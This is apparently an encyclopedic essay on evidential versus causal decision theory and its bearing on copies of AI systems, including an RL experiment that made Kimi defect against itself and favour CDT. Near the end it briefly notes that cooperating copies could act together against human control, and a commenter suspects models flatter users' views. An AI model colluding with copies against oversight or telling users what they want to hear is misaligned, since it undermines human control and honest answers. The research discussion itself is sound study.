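Lewis also complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because an evidentialist acts to get good news instead of good results. Something similar happens in Newcomb's problem. If an evidentialist could look inside the box for free before choosing, she would expect to take the thousand whatever she saw, and so would expect to find the box empty. Wells calculates that with a 90% reliable predictor she would pay up to $799,000 not to look.

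Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, don't think this is her worst mistake, since paying at least stops her from making a choice she now expects to regret. They offer a case in which paying achieves nothing. John's captors toss a fair coin and will release him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light, which is green 90% of the time after heads and red 90% of the time after tails. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure any later light is red too. His captors erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

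Suppose John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, he may be in the second round, where the light is red only because he paid in the first, so the red light is weaker evidence of tails. In a version where a bright and a dim light help to distinguish the two rounds, his confidence that he will be tortured is about 87% if he pays. An evidentialist therefore pays, although paying can't change how the coin landed and the captors torture people who pay exactly as often as people who don't.

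This is a problem for Ahmed's argument from the burden of proof, because that argument supports EDT only as long as no case shows that EDT gives plainly bad advice. The tickle defence doesn't help either, since the evidence comes from what John actually does, not from any desire he could notice beforehand. Isaacs and Levinstein also argue that, by Ahmed and Price's own reasoning, it is rational not to pay, because people who don't pay foreseeably do better than people who do.

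Ahmed had discussed the ostrich charge in 2021. He reserves the word "ostrich-like" for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes one think everything is fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it is no sign that everything really is fantastic. Ahmed grants that EDT does recommend "options that scramble their own signals of bad news", but he finds this defensible. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him about the pill, but still think it absurd for John to spend even a dollar to make bad news less informative.

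Isaacs and Levinstein's example doesn't show that cooperating with a twin is a mistake. In a version they mention without memory loss, John has a twin and both are sure of choosing alike, so John's choice is evidence about his twin's, as Alice's is about Bob's. But if Bob leaves his thousand, Alice actually gets a million, while nothing that John or his twin does with the lights can prevent any torture. Isaacs and Levinstein themselves point out that one can favour leaving the thousand in Newcomb's problem without managing the news. Functional decision theory (FDT), under which one chooses as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run, implies that one should leave the thousand but that John should not pay. The example is therefore stronger evidence against EDT as a general rule than against cooperation.

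### The agent as part of the world

Alice may still find it odd to treat her own decision as evidence, since it seems to be up to her. Ahmed thinks this reaction comes from imagining that our choices are made by some part of us that can intervene in the world without being subject to it. In his view, outside influences affect our decision-making as much as they affect our digestion. If Alice and Bob have similar stomachs and eat the same meal, her indigestion is evidence that he has it too. Likewise, if similar processes go on in both of them as they consider the same problem, her decision is evidence of his. She can make the decision herself and still learn from it, as an outside observer would.

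In the last chapter of his 2014 book, Ahmed uses similar considerations to criticise a thesis he attributes to Frank Ramsey, that a rational person must, while deliberating, treat her possible acts as irrelevant to anything in her past. If this were true, Alice couldn't treat her choice as evidence about the upbringing or habits of thought she and Bob share, and even an evidentialist would have little reason to cooperate.

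But a causalist can accept everything Ahmed says about the agent. Schwarz agrees with him that decision-makers are part of the natural world, and still thinks they should take the thousand. Gallow explains in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed* that the predictability of a choice matters a great deal to an evidentialist, because an unpredictable choice would be no evidence of what the predictor did, but makes no difference to a causalist. Ahmed's comparison with digestion therefore supports the claim that Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, but not the claim that she should act on that evidence.

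Ahmed's best support for this further claim is a bet about the agent's own past. Alice believes that past events determine everything she does. She must choose between two bets on *P*, the proposition that the past state of the world causes her to take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if *P* is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if *P* is true and loses $10 if it is false. The first bet pays $9 more in either case, and Alice can't affect the past, so a causalist tells her to take it. But if she takes it, *P* is false and she loses $1, whereas if she takes the second, *P* is true and she wins $1. Ahmed thinks it is clear that she should take the second.

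A causalist can insist on the first bet, as Weirich notes, because given that *P* is false, the second would have lost Alice even more. This is consistent, but it means choosing a bet she is sure to lose over one she is sure to win. Anyone who prefers the second bet has accepted that evidence about something she can't affect may outweigh dominance. She then needs another reason to defect against a twin who is certain to match her. Ahmed rejects a compromise in Newcomb's problem on which one leaves the thousand only if the predictor is infallible. A player who adopted the corresponding compromise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Lewis's payoffs, would cooperate with a perfect twin but defect if she thought there was even one chance in a billion that they would differ.

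## What follows for copies of an AI system?

Lewis allowed a player's replica to be a pattern of bits in a computer. If the player is itself a computer program, anyone with the program can make an exact replica. AI safety organisations have therefore taken an interest in Ahmed's subject, and two have supported his work.

The first was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Ahmed lists a US$40,000 grant from the institute, held jointly with Huw Price, for an international conference. The University of Cambridge's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence* ran from 13 to 19 May 2015 at Newnham College. The second was the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale, particularly from advanced AI. On its advice, the Effective Altruism Foundation paid £66,000 in October 2019 to free Ahmed from teaching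 for a year so that he could research EDT further and write another academic book about it.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page, the fund's managers made the grant because they thought a better understanding of non-causal reasoning might eventually help competing advanced AI systems reach more cooperative outcomes. They also wanted academic philosophers to pay more attention to the shortcomings of causal reasoning. But they were unsure whether such work would ever apply to AI safety. Ahmed's own list of publications, which runs to about 2018, includes nothing on copies of AI systems, and it is mainly other writers who have applied the twin prisoner's dilemma to them.

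### Exact copies

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), the philosopher John Leslie imagines having an exact copy, with no computer involved. He walks up to what looks like a giant mirror and touches flesh instead of glass. The universe is deterministic and has two mirror-image halves, and the flesh belongs to his double. If Leslie throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one at the corresponding bird in the other half.

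Leslie grants that he doesn't cause his double's throw. If a snake approaches, his double runs because of its own fear, not Leslie's. But Leslie can still make it certain that his double will throw a stone, by throwing one himself. He calls this "quasi-causing" the throw, and argues that it is as good as causing it for anyone who wants the second bird dead. Ahmed needs only the weaker claim that one throw is evidence of the other.

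Leslie sits opposite a computer that models him so well that its screen looks like a mirror. He and the replica play Lewis's game for minutes of freedom instead of dollars, with one button for confessing and one for staying silent. He has tested the replica by biting his tongue and waving his arms, and it has matched him every time. He thinks confessing would be foolish.

To show the flaw in the dominance argument, Leslie replaces the computer with an actor who watches him and tries to copy what he does. Confessing still gets Leslie a thousand more minutes whichever button the actor presses, but he should stay silent because his choice influences the actor's. A causalist will agree about the actor but say that the replica is different, because Leslie's choice doesn't influence it. Leslie answers that if a guarantee is equally reliable, it shouldn't matter whether causation provides it. He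 would still see strong reasons to stay silent if the replica matched him only 92% of the time.

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a version that doesn't require a symmetrical universe. A deterministic AI system wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of it, moves the copy far away, and gives both systems the same inputs. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Unless a computer malfunctions, they will make the same choice, because they are running the same computation on the same input. Carlsmith also imagines a whiteboard in each room. Whatever one system writes on its board, the other writes too, even if they are light-years apart and each would get ten million dollars if the boards differed.

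Carlsmith objects that CDT uses payoffs the system has no reason to expect. Suppose the system is 99% confident that its copy will defect. CDT then values defecting at $11,000 and cooperating at $10,000, which is a 1% chance of a million. But if the system cooperates, it is certain to get a million. A causalist can reply that CDT uses these figures only to rank the two acts. That reply is consistent, but it has the same drawback as in Ahmed's bet on the past, where the causalist takes a bet she is sure to lose. Carlsmith cites that bet as a simpler version of his own case.

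A deterministic program's code and inputs already settle what it will do, so only one of mutual cooperation and mutual defection is possible. This may raise doubt about whether the program chooses anything, but Carlsmith replies that people in a deterministic world would be in the same position. If they can still make choices, so can the program, which doesn't know its own output until it has finished deciding. He also thinks the argument for cooperating survives small differences between the copies, such as a copying error or hats of different colors, as long as their choices remain strongly correlated.

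Unlike either copy, the programmer causally determines what both copies do. If she wants them to earn as much as possible, even under CDT she should write a program that cooperates. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, distinguishes the philosophical question of which decision theory is right from the question of how to implement one in a machine. A causalist and an evidentialist could agree about which program to write for Carlsmith's twins but disagree about whether the program, once running, chooses rationally.

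### Why EDT and FDT agree about exact copies

Both EDT and FDT recommend cooperating with an exact copy, but for different reasons, as Heighn (2022) explains in *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*. An evidentialist treats her choice as evidence of her twin's, while someone who follows FDT reasons that she and her twin run the same decision procedure, so its output must be the same for both. Heighn compares them to two calculators working out 2 + 2. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 4, the other must too.

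Evidentialism and FDT differ when the player already has the evidence. Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser can see the million in its box. An evidentialist takes the thousand as well, because leaving it would give her no new evidence about the million. A follower of FDT considers what would have happened if FDT recommended taking both boxes. The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left out the million, so under FDT she should leave the thousand, even though she can see that taking it would give her $1,001,000. Schwarz objects that FDT treats what she can see as irrelevant.

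Something similar could happen with copies. Suppose one system sees a message that its copy has already cooperated. EDT then recommends defecting. FDT's recommendation is less clear, because the copy saw no such message, and the answer depends on whether two systems with different inputs still run the same procedure in the relevant sense.

### Copies that choose at random

Copies of a language model usually differ from Carlsmith's twins because their outputs are partly random. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with the same weights (the numbers adjusted in training) and the same prompt are equally likely to cooperate, but one may cooperate while the other defects. They would be exact twins only if the software removed the randomness or used the same random numbers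 for both.

How much one copy's choice reveals about the other's depends on what the model already knows about its cooperation rate. If it knows that it cooperates 90% of the time in this situation, its copy has a 90% chance of cooperating whatever the model does. In Lewis's terms, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, so their average is 0.5, just short of the 0.5005 that his payoffs require for cooperation. The average is 0.5 for any known rate, so an evidentialist who knew her rate would defect however high it was. This argument works like the tickle defence, with the known rate in place of the known desire.

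However, a model may not know its rate. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), a report on an experiment with a language model, compares asking a model for its rate to asking a person how often she plays paper in rock-paper-scissors. It calculates what EDT recommends under several assumptions about the rate, using smaller payoffs than Lewis's. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

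If two copies make the same choice with probability *p*, the expected payoff is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, for cooperating and 2(1 − *p*) for defecting. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff when *p* exceeds 0.75. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold when the temptation is half as large as the prize.

| Assumption about the cooperation rate | Match probability | EDT with Lewis's payoffs | EDT with the experiment's payoffs |
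|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0.5 | Defect | Defect |
| Every rate equally likely | 2/3 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Rates near 0% and 100% more likely (a Jeffreys prior) | 0.75 | Cooperate | Indifferent |
| Either 0% or 100%, equally likely | 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The table is an illustration and doesn't describe any actual model's beliefs about itself. It shows that sharing weights doesn't settle what an evidentialist should do. The second row uses the earlier calculation for Alice and a stranger from the same population. A model that starts there and then learns its rate by observing many of its own answers will end up close to the first row.

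A rule closer in spirit to FDT avoids this dependence on what the model knows. The model works out which cooperation rate would be best for it if every copy had the same rate, and then cooperates at that rate. With the experiment's payoffs, a player's average score equals the shared rate, so the best rate is 100%. If a lone defector got 4 points instead of 2, the best rate would be 75%, because occasional defection would then gain a player more than it lost. A model could cooperate 75% of the time only if it could choose at random with fixed odds.

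### Training a model against its own samples

The experiment used Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. They wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model with the same prompt. In one, two stallholders choose whether to hold or cut their prices. In another, each instance names an animal, and only the first letter counts. Some prompts raised the lone defector's gain from 2 points to 10. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

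At the start of training, Kimi went back and forth in its written reasoning about the stallholders. It noted that slashing the price dominates, then settled on holding it because the other instance would reach the same conclusion. Part of this reasoning assumed that the model's outputs were deterministic or nearly so. After 70 training steps, Kimi still noticed that the other stallholder was the same model, but it treated dominance as decisive and slashed the price.

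The change follows from how the researchers graded the answers. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and graded each answer by its average score against the other 15. Suppose 8 of the 16 cooperate. A cooperator faces 7 cooperators, for 1 point each, and 8 defectors, for −1 each, so its grade is −1/15. A defector faces 8 cooperators, for 2 points each, and 7 defectors, for 0 each, so its grade is 16/15. The mean of all 16 grades is 1/2. The training algorithm reinforces answers according to how far their grades are above or below the mean, so it makes defecting more likely and cooperating less likely.

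The same thing happens with any mixture. If 15 samples cooperate and 1 defects, the defector gets 2 and each cooperator gets 13/15. If all 16 cooperate, each gets the mean score of 1, so nothing changes until a sample defects. With these payoffs the mean always equals the share of cooperators, so it falls as defection spreads, and training makes the model score worse against itself. Training compares answers that faced nearly the same opponents, much as Lewis compared players in his reply to the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument.

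This result is not unique to Kimi. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied a family of learning algorithms that estimate the value of each action in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). These algorithms can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one whose actions are still the best available once the environment has responded to the policy. Against a copy, only defection is ratifiable, because defecting always earns more reward if the copy's policy is fixed. In some other Newcomb-like problems, the algorithms never settle on a policy.

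This result depends on independent random sampling. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that training would not produce the behaviour CDT recommends if the two copies shared their random numbers and so always acted alike. The result also depends on the scoring rule. If each player received the pair's combined score, mutual cooperation would earn 2, a mixed pair 1 and mutual defection 0, so training would favour cooperation.

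Learning to defect in these games also changed what Kimi said about decision theory in general, which is a less obvious effect. The researchers asked it 1,000 times to name the correct decision theory, and it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT after training. They also asked it 20 times whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and it said yes 18 times after training, up from zero before.

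For a broader measure, they used DTBench, a benchmark that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, it has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, of which 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands the theories. The other 130 test its attitudes, such as whether it recommends leaving the thousand in Newcomb's problem. After training, 24 of Kimi's answers on attitudes switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 switched the other way. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors or several parties, and 3 were abstract, so the change extended well beyond the kind of game Kimi had played.

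This is good evidence that such training can change a model's stated views, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes its set-up as very simplified and chosen to make the effect cheap to observe. According to the paper, companies are very unlikely to train models on games that so directly mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma. More realistic training with several agents may favour CDT only weakly, and later training might easily reverse the effect. Whether a developer should want to reverse it depends on the case. Cooperation between copies can help the people they serve by preventing conflicts between agents that work for the same company, but it can also harm them by making it easier for misaligned copies to act together against human control.

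The experiment also doesn't show that training moved Kimi away from the right answer. One commenter who generally prefers FDT thought FDT probably recommends defecting in this setting, and another agreed. Neither explained why in detail, but the grading suggests a reason. The prompts describe a game in which both players can gain, but the algorithm rewards an answer only for beating its group's mean, which the answers in a group can't all do. As another commenter put it, Kimi was really playing a zero-sum game. Universal cooperation would not help a model that took this into account and aimed to be reinforced.

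### What other models recommend

Before this kind of training, Kimi tended to favour FDT and related theories, as do other recent models. When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the same question about the correct theory, each named FDT 100 times out of 100. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an informal test from early 2026 in which the leading models took only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem but recommended smoking in the smoking lesion. Both FDT and Ahmed's EDT fit this combination, because Ahmed uses the tickle defence to reach the same verdict on smoking.

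Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that models which understood decision theory better, or were more capable in general, were more likely to leave the thousand. The benchmark's developers have since found the same pattern in newer models, with a correlation of about 0.8 between a model's score on the questions with correct answers and its preference for EDT over CDT. They don't know why. More capable models may recognise the strength of the arguments for leaving the thousand, or they may have learned from more text by people who favour it. A commenter on the Kimi experiment suspects that models are telling users what they want to hear, since people who ask about a theory as obscure as FDT usually like it.

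DTBench provides little evidence about whether these models prefer EDT or FDT, because the two theories agree on most of its questions. A commenter on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a discussion of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, looked at the questions where that model did not fully agree with EDT. The commenter thinks EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT wouldn't explain the disagreement there. The commenter also doubts that FDT clearly differs from an "updateless" version of EDT, which recommends the policy that would have looked best before one learned certain facts.

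A model's answers to such questions may also differ from how it plays. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering. This is compatible with their stated preference for FDT, because the report doesn't say the opponents were copies, and neither EDT nor FDT recommends cooperating with a player whose choice is unconnected to one's own. Kimi's play before training is more direct evidence, since its opponent was always another instance of itself. Its cooperation rate varied from prompt to prompt, and the researchers chose the 32 prompts partly for that variety.
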